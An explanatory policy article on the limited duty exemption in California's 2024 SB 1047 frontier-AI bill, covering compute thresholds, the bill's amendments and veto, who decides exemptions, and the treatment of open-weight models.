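# Limited duty exemptions in AI safety bills: when a developer can be exempted and who decides

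## What a limited duty exemption is and where the idea came from

A limited duty exemption is a provision in an AI safety law that frees the developer of a large AI model from most of the law's duties because the model appears unable to cause a catastrophe. The term comes from Senate Bill 1047 (SB 1047), which Senator Scott Wiener of San Francisco introduced in the California legislature in February 2024. The bill dealt with frontier models, which are general-purpose models at or near the highest level of capability of their time, and with harms on the scale of a biological weapon or a cyberattack costing $500 million. It initially let developers decide for themselves whether a model qualified for the exemption. Legislators deleted the exemption in June and passed the bill in August, and the governor vetoed it in September.

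The exemption therefore never took effect, but any law on catastrophic AI risk still faces the problem that led to it. Legislators have to define which models the law covers before anyone knows which are dangerous.

### Why the law covers harmless models

An AI model consists mainly of a very large set of numbers, called parameters or weights. During training, a computer runs data through the model and adjusts the weights to improve its outputs. *Training Compute Thresholds* (Heim and Koessler, 2024) defines training compute as the total number of operations this process takes. The usual unit is the FLOP, one arithmetic operation on numbers with a decimal point. One Nvidia A100, an AI chip, performs about 1.9 × 10^20 FLOP in a week at its rated speed. SB 1047 applied to models trained with more than 10^26 FLOP, so a developer would have needed roughly 10,000 of those chips running at full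 speed for a year to reach the threshold.

A line of this kind is called a compute threshold. Regulators like compute thresholds because developers can estimate training compute before they start, the amount is easy to calculate, and outsiders, such as the company renting out the chips, can check it. Compute also has some connection with danger. Researchers have found regular relationships, known as scaling laws, between the compute spent on a model and the size of its prediction errors, and models with smaller errors tend to be more capable. President Biden's executive order of October 2023, which is no longer in force, set a reporting duty for models trained with more than 10^26 operations. The EU's AI Act presumes that a general-purpose model trained with more than 10^25 operations poses systemic risk.

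However, a model's danger depends on what it can do, and compute measures only what went into training it. *Risk thresholds for frontier AI* (2024) calls training compute a "very imperfect proxy" for risk, because compute is an indirect sign of capability and capability is itself an indirect sign of risk. A more direct measure of risk is a capability evaluation, which tests what a model can actually do, such as whether it can find and exploit a flaw in a power grid's software. But testers need a model to test, and some precautions have to be taken earlier. For example, a developer that wants to prevent theft of the weights has to secure its computers before training begins. Compute is a worse measure than an evaluation, but it is attractive because it is available by then.

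A compute threshold can cover harmless models and miss dangerous ones. *SB 1047 (Wiener)* (2024), the Assembly Committee on Privacy and Consumer Protection's staff analysis of the bill for a June 2024 hearing, acknowledges both possibilities. Models trained with 10^26 FLOP might turn out to be completely harmless, in which case developers and the state would spend effort on the wrong models. Better data and designs might also one day make a 10^25 FLOP model dangerous, and the bill would miss it. In his *SB 1047 Veto Message* (2024), Governor Gavin Newsom emphasized the second possibility, warning that small specialized models could prove as dangerous as large ones or more so.

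An exemption helps with only one of these errors, by freeing harmless models that the threshold covers from the bill's duties. To cover dangerous models below the threshold, legislators would need a different test or a lower threshold, which would also cover more harmless models.

The exemption would probably have mattered often. According to the committee's analysis, the most advanced models of mid-2024 were at about a tenth of the bill's threshold, and Heim and Koessler estimated that training compute was growing about fourfold a year. At that pace the largest models would have passed the threshold in around 20 months. It was "possible, but unlikely", according to the analysis, that GPT-4, then one of the leading models, could cause a harm of the kind the bill listed. If the first models over the threshold had been only somewhat more capable than GPT-4, a fair share of them might have qualified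 for the exemption.

Heim and Koessler recommend a similar approach in general terms. They want regulators to use compute as an initial filter to identify which models to examine, and then use capability evaluations to help decide which safeguards a model needs. They think precautionary duties can be based on compute alone, as long as developers can drop them later if they prove unnecessary. An exemption is a way to write into law that developers can drop those duties.

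The later step is harder than it sounds, because a model can change after its developer finishes training it. Fine-tuning is further training of a finished model on new data. It usually takes around 1% of the compute used in the original training run, according to Heim and Koessler in 2024. Yet fine-tuning and other improvements after training can raise performance as much as a five- to twentyfold increase in training compute would. The Assembly committee's analysis makes a rougher comparison. Leaked figures, which it treats with some caution, suggest that OpenAI trained GPT-4 on 13 trillion tokens (fragments of text), while OpenAI has said that a model's behavior starts to change after fine-tuning on 50 to 100 examples, or some 200,000 tokens. That is a ratio of 65 million to one. A change in behavior is not the same as a new ability to build weapons, so this comparison is not evidence that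 a small amount of fine-tuning makes a safe model dangerous. But because so little data can change a model's behavior, the bill's drafters could not judge a model only in the state in which it left training.

The problem is worst with open-weight models, whose weights anyone can download. Users can run such a model on their own machines, fine-tune it and remove its safeguards, and the developer cannot recall the copies. Anyone who exempts the model must predict what users will be able to do with it.

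### Exemption, threshold, safe harbor, waiver

Legislators have other ways of lightening a developer's load, and public argument about AI bills often runs them together.

A threshold decides whether the law applies at all, so the developer of a model below it has nothing to file and no case to make. The law does apply to a model above the threshold, and to exempt it, someone has to find a reason specific to that model why most of the law should not apply. Exemptions also require more judgment. Engineers can count the operations in a training run and should roughly agree on whether it passed 10^26 FLOP, but they may well disagree about whether the resulting model could help someone attack a power grid. Legislators who find a threshold too broad can raise it, or let an agency do so, but the change applies to every model at once, including any dangerous model between the old threshold and the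 new one.

A safe harbor protects a developer from some or all legal liability for harm if the developer has carried out certain duties. An exempt developer does not have those duties. For a time, SB 1047's exemption included something like a small safe harbor. A developer that had wrongly claimed the exemption in good faith still counted as compliant if it reported the error within 30 days of the end of training and stopped operating the model until it met the ordinary duties.

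A regulator that grants a waiver agrees not to apply a rule to someone the rule plainly covers, often for a fixed period and on conditions. Its reasons may have little to do with safety. For example, compliance may be impractical, or the regulator may want to allow an experiment. Under SB 1047, a developer could claim the exemption only on the ground that its model lacked dangerous capabilities, and it needed no official's consent. An exemption that a regulator grants on application is closer to a waiver, but the regulator must still apply the test in the statute and cannot excuse a developer just because the rule is inconvenient.

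The exemption was limited in that an exempt developer still had duties under SB 1047. It had to certify to the state, under penalty of perjury, the basis for its claim to the exemption. It also had to report certain safety incidents, such as a model engaging in sustained unsafe behavior that no user had asked for and that raised the risk of serious harm.

### The course of SB 1047

The bill was introduced in the Senate on February 7, 2024, according to the legislative tracker LegiPlex. Its sponsors were the advocacy groups Center for AI Safety Action Fund, Economic Security California Action and Encode Justice. Industry associations, including the California Chamber of Commerce, opposed it.

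In the spring the mechanism was called a "positive safety determination", as the Senate Judiciary Committee's *SB 1047 (Wiener)* (2024) describes in its analysis of the March 20 text. Before training a covered model (one that met the bill's definition), a developer had to ask whether it could reasonably rule out that the model would have, or come close to having, a hazardous capability, meaning an ability to make mass-casualty weapons or comparably severe harms significantly easier to bring about. If it could, it certified this to the Frontier Model Division, a new state office that the bill would have set up. If it could not, it had to protect the model against theft, build in a way to shut it down and write a safety and security protocol, which was a plan for testing and guarding the model. After training, it tested the model and asked the question again.

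The April 8 version of the bill, the California Legislature's *Safe and Secure Innovation for Frontier Artificial Intelligence Systems Act* (2024), still used the term "positive safety determination". The April 16 amendments, printed in the California Legislature's *Safe and Secure Innovation for Frontier Artificial Intelligence Models Act* (2024), replaced it with "limited duty exemption" throughout.

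The same amendments that changed the name also made the determination optional. Before April 16, the bill said that every developer of a covered model "shall" determine, before training, whether its model qualified; the amended bill said "may". A developer that did not want an exemption could then go straight to the ordinary duties. The new name fits this change, because "limited duty exemption" describes a legal benefit that a company can choose whether to claim, whereas "positive safety determination" sounds like a finding that a model is safe, which every responsible company ought to make. The test for qualifying stayed the same in substance.

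The Senate passed the bill with the exemption on May 21, 32 to 1. In the Assembly, it went first to the Committee on Privacy and Consumer Protection, whose staff proposed removing the exemption. At the June 18 hearing, Wiener accepted the committee's amendments in his opening remarks and specifically mentioned this one (transcript in CalMatters, *Assembly Standing Committee on Privacy and Consumer Protection*, 2024). The committee approved the bill 8 to 0, and the amended text followed on June 20.

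Developers would still have assessed their own models after the exemption was removed, and Wiener told the same hearing that they would need no government permission to develop or release one. The final text, reproduced in AGORA's archive copy of the *Safe and Secure Innovation for Frontier AI Act (SB 1047)* (2024), required the developer of any covered model to assess before release whether the model was reasonably capable of causing or materially enabling a critical harm, the bill's term for the catastrophes it listed. A developer that concluded its model was not could presumably have used lighter safeguards. It would still have had to keep a safety and security protocol, pay for an independent audit every year from 2026 and send the attorney general an annual signed statement of compliance. Under the spring text, the same conclusion would have exempted the developer from most of the bill's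 duties.

The Assembly passed this version on August 28 by 48 votes to 16, and the Senate agreed to the Assembly's changes the next day by 30 to 9. Newsom vetoed it on September 29. His message does not mention the exemption, but he objected that the bill applied strict standards "to even the most basic functions" whenever a large system performed them, and he wanted lawmakers to consider a system's actual risks instead of its cost and compute. The exemption for models without dangerous capabilities, which the legislature had removed three months earlier, would have met only part of that objection. It depended on what a model could do, while Newsom was also concerned with where people deploy a system and with what data.

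### Who could decide

Within one session, California's legislators tried both letting developers decide whether they were exempt and having no exemption at all. They could also have written exempt classes into the statute, let a regulator rule on applications, or relied on outside assessors. The June amendments went partway toward using outside assessors. From 2028, a developer would have needed a certificate of compliance from an accredited auditor before releasing a covered model, but the certificate would have confirmed that the developer had met its duties, not excused it from them. By August the legislature had replaced this requirement with the annual audit.

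These arrangements differ most in who bears the burden of proof, and so who loses when the evidence is inconclusive. Because tests for dangerous capabilities often leave room for doubt, the burden of proof may decide more cases than the wording of the standard does. Timing also matters, because a mistake found before release delays the developer, but nobody can undo a mistake after an open-weight release.

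| Who decides | Who bears the burden of proof | Before or after release |
|---|---|---|
| The developer, by its own signed statement | The developer needs only to satisfy itself; the state has to show that the claim was wrong | Before release, possibly before training; any challenge by the state comes later |
| Nobody: every covered model carries the full duties | The developer, who must show that it met the duties; there is no exemption to prove | No decision on exemption; the developer assesses the model before release |
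| The legislature, by exempting classes of developer or model in advance | The developer, but only to show that it belongs to the class | Before release, and usually before the model exists |
| A regulator, on application | The developer, who has to persuade the regulator | Before release if the developer applies early enough; otherwise after |
| An outside assessor | The developer, who has to satisfy the assessor | Before release where the law requires a certificate; after release where it requires periodic audits |

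## Developers decide for themselves: the exemption in SB 1047

The last and fullest version of the exemption is in the June 5, 2024 text of the California Legislature's *Senate Bill No. 1047* (2024), which the Assembly's amendments replaced fifteen days later. Under this text, a developer judged whether its own model was exempt, gave the state its reasons under penalty of perjury, and could go ahead without waiting for a reply. Much of the argument over the exemption depends on details such as how sure the developer had to be and what happened if it was wrong.

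### Which models needed an exemption

The June amendments changed which models the bill covered. In the April 16 text of the California Legislature's *Senate Bill No. 1047* (2024), a model was covered if its developer used more than 10^26 FLOP to train it. It was also covered if the developer used less but could reasonably expect it to match a model trained with 10^26 FLOP in 2024 on common benchmarks, the standard tests for comparing models. The benchmark clause accounted for better training methods, which let developers get the same ability from less compute.

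The June text dropped the benchmark clause and added a cost threshold. A model was now covered only if its training took more than 10^26 FLOP and that much compute would cost over $100 million at average market prices for cloud computing. The developer could estimate this cost itself, as long as the estimate was reasonable. The $100 million threshold would rise with inflation from 2026, but the FLOP threshold would stay the same.

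Because computing keeps getting cheaper, some models would have fallen outside the bill under the price condition, without needing an exemption. If a 10^26 FLOP training run cost $120 million one year and $60 million a few years later, the later model would not have been covered, regardless of its capabilities. This would have helped developers of models that had become ordinary, but training cost is an even weaker sign of danger than a FLOP count.

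Developers didn't need an exemption for a derivative model, meaning a copy or modified version of an existing one, because most duties stayed with the original developer. The June text also limited this by counting a model as new if someone fine-tuned it with more than 25% of the compute used to train the original.

### What counted as a hazardous capability

A covered model had a hazardous capability if someone could use it to enable one of these harms:

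- the creation or use of a chemical, biological, radiological or nuclear weapon that results in mass casualties
- at least $500 million of damage through cyberattacks on critical infrastructure, in one incident or several related ones
- at least $500 million of damage by a model acting autonomously, where its conduct would be a crime if a human did it with the necessary mental state, and where it causes bodily harm, theft or damage to property
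- other grave threats to public safety of comparable severity.

The model had to play some part in the harm, and the harm had to be "significantly more difficult to cause" without access to a certain class of models. The June amendments changed that class.

The April definition compared a world with the model to a world with no covered models. Suppose a criminal group uses a covered model to write emails and keep its accounts while it plans an attack on a power grid. The model teaches the group nothing about power grids, but the attack might have been significantly harder to organize without any covered model. Read literally, the April definition could therefore have treated a good office assistant as hazardous. The June text instead uses a world that lacks only the covered models that do not qualify for an exemption. The group could still use any exempt model, or any model below the threshold,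 for its office work, so a model is hazardous only if it adds significantly to what those models can do.

This fixes the office assistant problem but makes the definition circular. Whether a model is exempt depends on whether it has a hazardous capability, which in turn depends on which models are exempt. A court could probably avoid the circularity by considering models in order of release. It would compare the earliest covered model with the noncovered ones. If that model added little, it would be exempt and become part of the baseline for the next. The baseline would then rise with every exemption, so small increases in hazardous capability could add up to a large one.

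A capability also counted if it appeared only after outside experts fine-tuned or otherwise modified the model to demonstrate it. The bill listed removing a model's safeguards as one such modification, so a developer could not argue that its model was harmless just because it refused dangerous requests.

It is less clear how much modification the developer had to allow for. The bill's definition of a post-training modification covered changes "by any means" and set no limit on the compute they used. The 25% rule suggests a limit, since anyone who exceeds it has made a new model and is responsible for it, but that limit is high. For a model trained with 2 × 10^26 FLOP, it is 5 × 10^25 FLOP, or 25 times what fine-tuning usually takes if Heim and Koessler's estimate of 1% of training compute is right. The staff of the Assembly Committee on Privacy and Consumer Protection proposed a replacement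 rule that made the original developer responsible for its model's safety under up to 3 × 10^25 FLOP of fine-tuning. They had a similar worry about that rule, writing, "It is not clear that this is possible."

### From excluding a possibility to reasonable assurance

Until June, a developer qualified for the exemption if it could "reasonably exclude the possibility" that its model had a hazardous capability or might come close to having one. Under the June text, it had to "provide reasonable assurance" that the model did not have such a capability and would not come close. Under a new definition, reasonable assurance does not mean "full certainty or practical certainty".

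The old wording was hard on developers because a general-purpose model can be misused in endless ways, so a critic could always describe another possibility that the developer had not excluded. Under the new wording, the developer has to make a case from evidence, and the case can succeed even if some doubt remains. Auditors use the same phrase, "reasonable assurance", for a level of confidence that is high but short of a guarantee. Since at least April, the bill had also required the safety and security protocol to provide reasonable assurance that a developer following it would avoid catastrophic harm, so the amendment aligned the test for exemption with the test for the protocol.

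It is unclear how much the amendment would have changed, partly because neither phrase comes with a number. If a developer concluded from its tests that there was a 3% chance its model could help someone build a biological weapon, the text doesn't specify whether it had reasonable assurance. The June text also kept the cautious parts of the old standard, which required the model to stay well short of a hazardous capability, with "a reasonable margin for safety", after allowing for modifications. The amendment probably mattered most for a developer with good but incomplete evidence that later had to defend its claim in court.

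### Claiming the exemption before training

Section 22603(a) let a developer claim the exemption before it started training. There is no model to test at that point, so the developer had to compare its planned model with an existing one. It could claim the exemption if the planned model would have "equal or lesser general capability". The existing model had to either already have a limited duty exemption or be a noncovered model that "manifestly lacks hazardous capabilities", which presumably means that its harmlessness is obvious without special tests.

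The April version was stricter, because the new model also had to score lower than the reference model on every benchmark relevant to the definition of a covered model. By June that definition no longer mentioned benchmarks, so such a requirement would have had nothing to refer to, and the June test is best understood as a test of general capability alone. This helped developers in two ways. An anomalous result on one benchmark could no longer defeat a claim, and a new model exactly as good as the reference model now passed instead of failing.

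Before training a model, a developer can more easily compare it with an existing model than judge whether it will be safe. The developer knows roughly how much compute and data it will use, and can use scaling laws to roughly estimate the model's overall performance. It can then say with some confidence that the model will be weaker than a particular existing one, even if it can't say what the model will be able to do. If people have already tested the existing model for dangerous capabilities, the developer benefits from their work.

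Scaling laws predict overall performance much better than particular skills, and a model that is weaker in general can still be stronger in virology. The bill did not define general capability or explain how comparing models on it fitted with the definition of the exemption, which still required reasonable assurance about hazardous capabilities specifically. A developer that trained its model on an unusual amount of virology would have been unwise to rely on the comparison alone.

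The bill required the Frontier Model Division to issue guidance by July 1, 2026, with technical thresholds and benchmarks for this comparison. The division would consider how much compute developers had used for covered models with and without hazardous capabilities, as well as any similar thresholds in federal law. It would review the guidance at least every 24 months. Courts could impose the bill's civil penalties for violations from January 1, 2026, so developers would have been exposed to penalties for six months without official benchmarks.

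A developer claiming the exemption had to consider any existing guidance from the division or the federal National Institute of Standards and Technology (NIST), as well as the practices of companies with comparable models. It then sent the division a sworn certification, and the division could charge a fee for the certification.

### Claiming it after training

A developer that had no exemption when it started training could still get one afterward. During training, it had to meet the full duties, including writing a safety and security protocol that specified which tests and results would be enough to provide reasonable assurance. After training, section 22603(c) required it to run those tests and determine whether the model qualified.

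Fixing the tests in advance is useful because a company with a finished model and a launch date is tempted to decide that whatever results it got are good enough. The protocol also had to describe how the tests allowed for fine-tuning by outside experts, and to give enough detail for others to repeat them. But the developer chose the tests and the passing results itself. It could also revise the protocol, as long as it followed its own written procedure and sent the division an updated copy within 10 business days.

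After reaching its conclusion, the developer had to file a certification that gave the basis for that conclusion and the methods and results of the tests. This was much more than it had to provide when claiming the exemption before training. The filing was due within 90 days and no more than 30 days after the model went into commercial, public or widespread use. A developer could therefore release a model as exempt and send the state its test results up to a month later. That delay is tolerable for a model that runs on the company's own servers, but thousands of people could have copies of an open-weight model before anyone at the division read the filing.

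### When a claim was wrong

The bill treated mistakes differently depending on how the developer made them and how quickly it owned up.

The 30-day rule for good-faith errors suits a company that claimed the exemption before training and then found that its model was far more capable than it had forecast. The company would learn this within days of finishing training and could correct the mistake before release. But by then it would already have trained a potentially dangerous model without the protections against theft that the bill would otherwise have required.

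The deadline ran from the end of training, regardless of when the developer found the error, so an error discovered 45 days after training was not covered. The rule also protected only exemptions claimed before training, under subdivision (a). A developer that claimed the exemption after testing its finished model apparently had to rely on section 22603(h), a separate provision on unreasonable exemptions.

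Under that provision, a developer that relied on an unreasonable exemption still owed all the ordinary duties. An exemption was unreasonable if the developer reached the wrong conclusion because it had failed to take into account weaknesses in its testing or reasonably foreseeable risks. An exemption was therefore not unreasonable if the developer tested carelessly but happened to be right about its model, or if it was wrong after considering everything it should have considered.

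The bill went on to describe what was foreseeable. A risk or a weakness in testing counted if one of the following had already identified it by the time the developer released its model:

- another developer of a comparable or comparably powerful model
- NIST or the Frontier Model Division
- an independent standards or testing organization that NIST or the division had cited.

This gave developers a reason to keep up with each other's findings. If one company discovered that a common biology test missed certain abilities, its competitors could no longer safely rely on that test. The text was not limited to published findings, though, so on a literal reading a developer could lose its exemption because of something a rival had kept secret.

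The provision gave less guidance about a model that went beyond existing ones than about models at a level others had already reached. Developers behind the leader could learn from the companies ahead of them, but the leader might have had no comparable model to learn from, and the list did not include weaknesses in its tests that nobody else had noticed. The text did not call the list exhaustive, so a court might still have found other risks foreseeable, especially ones that the developer had found itself and ignored.

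### What an exempt developer still owed

The exemption removed the expensive duties and left some reporting duties and general rules in place.

| Matter | Covered model without an exemption | Exempt model |
|---|---|---|
| Security | Protect the model against theft and misuse, including by sophisticated attackers | No duty |
| Shutdown | Be able to shut down the model and the copies under the developer's control | No duty |
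| Safety and security protocol | Write it, follow it, review it every year and file it with the state | No duty |
| Starting training and releasing the model | Hold back if an unreasonable risk of catastrophic harm remains | No duty |
| Safeguards at release | Prevent people from using hazardous capabilities, directly or through derivative models, to cause catastrophic harm | No duty |
| Sworn statements | Certify compliance every year, signed by the chief technology officer or someone more senior | Certify the basis for the exemption once |
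| Safety incidents | Report within 72 hours, including theft of the weights and failed controls | Report within 72 hours, but only certain incidents |
| Re-evaluation | Periodically review procedures and safeguards as models improve | The same duty, with little to review |
| Prices | Publish a uniform price schedule if selling access | The same |
| Employees | Let staff report violations without retaliation and provide an anonymous internal channel | The same |

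An exempt developer had to report only unsafe behavior that no user had asked for and unauthorized use of a hazardous capability of the model. Since an exempt model was not supposed to have hazardous capabilities, reporting such use would practically have been an admission that the exemption was wrong. The developer did not have to report the theft of the model's weights. That is consistent if the model is harmless, but if the developer had misjudged it, the state might not hear about a theft.

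The protection for employees may have been the most useful check on false exemption claims. It covered contractors and unpaid advisors who worked on hazardous capabilities, as well as ordinary staff. An engineer who saw worrying test results and then learned that the company had claimed an exemption could go to the attorney general if they had reasonable cause to believe the company was breaking the rules.

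The exemption saved developers more if they claimed it before training. A developer that did so avoided nearly all the costs, including testing. One that qualified only after training had already paid to secure the model, write a protocol and run the tests, so it avoided only the later costs of safeguards, annual reviews and continuing security.

### Three developers under the June text

Larch, Fern and Nettle are three hypothetical companies. Larch plans to train a model with 2 × 10^26 FLOP at a cost of $150 million, which exceeds both the compute and price thresholds. It wants the model to be more capable than any that exists, so it has nothing to compare it with and cannot claim the exemption in advance. It secures its computers, builds in a shutdown mechanism, writes a protocol and starts training.

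When training ends, Larch gives copies of the model to outside biologists and security experts, who remove its safeguards and fine-tune it on technical material. If they find that it gives an attacker little help beyond what noncovered models provide, Larch can certify that it is exempt, file its results and drop most of its precautions. If a fine-tuned copy gives real help in planning an attack on a water system, Larch remains under the full duties, though it can still release the model if its safeguards leave no unreasonable risk. Mixed results are harder to handle because Larch itself decides whether they provide the reasonable assurance it needs to claim the exemption.

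Fern is about a year behind. It plans a cheaper model trained with 1.5 × 10^26 FLOP, which would cost about $113 million at the price per FLOP that Larch paid. If Larch has already claimed an exemption and Fern expects its own model to be no more capable, Fern can claim one before it starts training. It files a certification explaining the comparison and skips the protocol and the tests. To make the comparison honestly, Fern needs to know how capable Larch's model is, which is easy to find out if Larch sells access to it or has published good benchmark results. The state would be less help, because the division was to publish only summaries of the certifications it received.

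If Larch found a hazardous capability in its model, Fern can't use that model as a reference, even though Fern's own model will be weaker and might well be harmless. Fern has to find another exempt model at its level or go through the full process. If Fern's model unexpectedly turns out stronger than Larch's exempt one, Fern has 30 days to report the error and must stop running the model until it catches up on its duties. If Fern had kept its training run to 1.2 × 10^26 FLOP, the run would have cost $90 million and Fern would have had nothing to file.

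Nettle is training an enormous model that only forecasts the weather. Training uses 3 × 10^26 FLOP and costs $225 million, more than either of the others. The model will be unable to write code or answer a question about chemistry, so almost any small language model has greater general capability, and many of those are clearly harmless. Nettle could therefore claim the exemption before training began. Without the exemption, it would have to write plans to prevent terrorists from using its weather model.

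However, if Nettle's model designs proteins, it might help someone make a biological weapon. Its general capability would be just as low, and the comparison with a general-purpose model would come out the same way, but that comparison shows very little about a specialized model. Nettle would then have to address the danger directly, because the exemption's definition also required assurance about hazardous capabilities.

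### Why supporters wanted the exemption

Supporters mainly argued that most early covered models would probably qualify for the exemption. The developers of those models would do some paperwork and perhaps some testing, and only developers of dangerous models would have lasting duties. Legislators could therefore set the compute threshold low enough to cover the earliest dangerous model without putting much burden on other developers.

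The exemption would also have concentrated the cost of testing on a few companies. If ten developers trained covered models in one year and three were competing for the lead, those three would have to assess their models from scratch. Once one of them found no hazardous capability and claimed the exemption, the other seven could compare their models with that one. Testing would then focus on the most capable models, where the uncertainty is greatest because nobody knows in advance at what level of capability models become dangerous. The leaders can also best afford the testing. However, if a leader missed a hazardous capability, the developers relying on its assessment could miss it too.

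The exemption would have partly adjusted as models improved. Once the leading companies' models became hazardous, those companies could no longer have claimed the exemption, and the best exempt model would have stayed at the level they had reached just before. Companies behind them would have kept qualifying until they passed that level, and then would have had to take on the full duties. Legislators would not have had to predict when this would happen or amend the threshold.

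Supporters also stressed that the exemption was optional, so the bill did not require anyone to prove that a model was safe before training it. This is a fair reply to critics who thought developers needed an exemption to train a large model, but it is slightly too simple. Any developer that trained a covered model without an exemption had to test the finished model to see whether it qualified and report the result, even if the developer did not want the exemption.

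Under SB 1047, developers would not have had to wait for permission to release a model. A licensing office with a small staff might take months to evaluate an application, and a few months can decide who leads the industry. The division would have reviewed certifications once a year and advised the attorney general about possible violations, so it could not have delayed a release, even one it thought was dangerous. The attorney general would have had to go to court, and the bill reserved orders to stop or delete a model for cases of actual harm or an imminent threat to public safety.

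Besides aiding enforcement, the filings would have informed the division's guidance. The division had to consider them when revising it, so early developers' test results would gradually have produced better benchmarks for later ones.

### Open-weight models

A developer that wanted to release the weights of a covered model almost needed the exemption. Without it, the developer had to put reasonable safeguards in place to prevent people from using the model's hazardous capabilities, or a derivative model, to cause catastrophic harm. A company that runs a model on its own servers can monitor requests, block some of them and close accounts, but once it publishes the weights, it can do none of this for the copies on other people's computers. It is hard to see how an open release of a model with a hazardous capability could satisfy the bill.

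With the exemption, the developer could publish the weights and had no duty to control what happened to them. The claim that SB 1047 banned open-weight models over the threshold was therefore wrong, at least about the June 5 text. In practice, the bill would have stopped developers from openly releasing covered models with hazardous capabilities. Whether that is a good rule depends on how dangerous those capabilities are compared with the benefits of open release. The rule looks worse to people who think $500 million in damage is a low bar for calling a capability hazardous.

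Developers of open and closed models faced the same test for the exemption, in which they had to assume that experts would fine-tune the model and remove its safeguards. With an open-weight model, this will happen soon after release. The assumption is stricter for a closed model, because the company can limit who fine-tunes it and how. Developers that failed the test could rely on safeguards instead, but this option was mostly unavailable to those releasing open models.

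The June text made some allowances for open release. The shutdown duty applied only to computers controlled by the original developer or the operator of a computing cluster. Another clause excluded models provided under standard licenses that the parties had not negotiated individually, which include most open-weight licenses. The division also had to appoint an advisory committee for open-source AI, which would write evaluation guidelines for developers of open models without hazardous capabilities.

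The rule on good-faith errors was poorly suited to openly released models. It required a developer that had wrongly claimed the exemption to stop operating the model, but after an open release a developer can stop only its own copies. Almost all the protection therefore had to come from deciding correctly before release whether the model qualified for the exemption.

### Whether honest claims would have held up

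Some of the exemption's supporters backed the bill only if honest claims would survive a challenge. If a developer tested its model properly, found nothing, and still lost in court because somebody could imagine a modification that made it dangerous, developers would stop relying on the exemption and take on the full duties even for harmless models. These supporters thought, for example, that developers could already rule out hazardous capabilities in GPT-4 fairly well, and that the law would not be worth having if such a claim failed. They also worried that developers might test badly and face no consequences.

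The June text gave an honest developer a good deal of protection. The standard required less than practical certainty, and to defeat an exemption as unreasonable, the attorney general had to show both that the developer was wrong about its model and that it had overlooked something foreseeable. The division also had to propose model jury instructions, which the state's Judicial Council could adopt. These would have focused a jury on the quality of the developer's work, because they had to cover how carefully it had investigated and measured the risks, as far as the state of the art allowed, and how its protocol compared with those of similar companies.

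The open-ended language on post-training modifications was the main threat to an honest exemption claim, because a determined lawyer could always propose a longer or cleverer round of fine-tuning. Limiting the time allowed for modifications, or capping their compute well below 25%, would have reduced that risk but excluded some modifications that might happen. Better tests would have reduced the risk without excluding them. While tests remained poor, the provisions that protected a careful developer would also have protected one whose tests had a flaw nobody else had noticed yet.

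## No covered model is exempt: why California removed the exemption

Two groups with opposite aims criticized the exemption in June 2024. The staff of the Assembly's privacy committee wanted every developer of a covered model to be subject to the bill's duties. The California Chamber of Commerce (CalChamber) opposed the bill and thought its duties were unworkable, but the staff quoted CalChamber's argument when they proposed removing the exemption.

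### The committee's case

The staff of the Assembly Committee on Privacy and Consumer Protection gave two reasons of their own. They found it confusing that the bill had developers assess a model before it existed. They also pointed out that the bill was based on the assumption that models above a certain compute threshold are inherently risky, and concluded that it "makes little sense to fully exempt a subset of these models".

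The second reason is stronger than it first looks. Legislators use a compute threshold because nobody knows in advance which models are dangerous. If developers can then exempt a model based on their own tests, the law relies on them having that same knowledge. The staff didn't spell this out, but it is probably the best argument for their position.

The staff also thought the duties were light. The bill applied only to models that cost over $100 million to train, and its risk assessments broadly matched national and international guidelines and procedures that the companies already claimed to follow. The staff called basic risk assessment, together with a ban on release in extreme cases, "the bare minimum" that Californians should expect. If the duties were as light as they thought, the developer of a harmless model would lose little by carrying them out, and the state would learn something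 about every covered model. Their analysis opens with a letter from current and former OpenAI employees warning that AI companies have strong financial incentives to avoid oversight, which is a reason not to let a company decide how much oversight it gets.

However, "fully exempt" was an overstatement, since an exempt developer still had to certify its reasons under oath and report some incidents. The staff also didn't believe that every model above the threshold was risky. They thought it might make no sense to test 10^26 FLOP models rigorously in five years, when models a thousand times larger existed. They accepted that some covered models should be exempted, but they wanted a state office, the Frontier Model Division, to exempt them in groups by updating the compute threshold every year from 2027.

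A higher threshold is simple to apply, but it frees developers based on how much compute they used to train a model, regardless of what the model does. Of the three hypothetical models in the previous section, Nettle's weather model used the most compute, at 3 × 10^26 FLOP. If the division had raised the threshold to 2.5 × 10^26 FLOP, it would have freed Larch, whose model was the most capable in the world, and Fern, but not Nettle.

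The staff's two reasons also support different amendments. If the problem was that developers had to judge a model before training it, the committee could have stopped them from claiming the exemption before training but still let them claim it afterward. Larch could then still have tested its finished model and dropped most of its duties, while Fern would have had to run its own tests. Only the argument about inherent risk supports removing both options, as the committee did.

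### The Chamber's catch-22

The Chamber made its argument in a March 2024 coalition letter against the "positive safety determination", as the exemption was then called (CalChamber, 2024), and by June it had reused most of the wording for the limited duty exemption. The Chamber argued that a developer can find out what a model can do only by training and testing it, but the bill requires the developer to determine that the model is safe before training begins. It concluded that the developer can never begin, and that the bill "effectively places developers in a perpetual catch-22" that prevents them from training frontier models.

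Another trade group, Chamber of Progress, made a more modest version of the argument in April. Its *CA SB 1047 AI Safety Bill OPPOSE* (2024) called a positive safety determination "effectively impossible" because it had to come before anyone could know the model's capabilities. This claim is about how hard the determination was to get. CalChamber's conclusion that developers couldn't train at all follows only if the bill also prohibited training without one.

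The June 5 version allows a developer to train a covered model without an exemption. Section 22603(b) lists what a developer must do before training a covered model that is "not the subject of a limited duty exemption", and that list would be pointless if such training were illegal. A developer could therefore train the model first and, as Larch does, claim an exemption afterward under section 22603(c).

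The Chamber's own lobbyist had described this route a month earlier. Ronak Daylami, writing for the Chamber and nine other trade groups on May 8, objected that the new name had changed nothing of substance (Daylami, *SB 1047 Sen. Approps. Coalition Oppose*, 2024). She wrote that until a developer could claim the exemption, it had to meet the same requirements as a developer that couldn't make a positive safety determination, such as being able to shut the model down. She was right that the new name left those requirements in place. But the word "until" implies that a developer could go ahead before it qualified, subject to those requirements.

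A better version of the catch-22 could have relied on a different clause, but a developer could meet that clause's demanding condition without predicting its model's abilities. Section 22603(b) also barred developers from starting training if there remained an unreasonable risk that someone, or the model itself, could use the model's hazardous capabilities to cause catastrophic harm. A developer that doesn't know what its model will be able to do might struggle to show that the risk is reasonable. But the clause covered only the risk left after precautions, and the bill accepted a protocol whose safeguards would be enough to prevent the harm even if the model turned out to be hazardous. Larch could therefore have argued that training a dangerous model inside a secure data center, with a working shutdown mechanism, posed an acceptable risk.

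The Chamber was right that a developer at the frontier, like Larch, couldn't get the exemption before training, so it had to pay for security and a protocol before it knew whether they were necessary.

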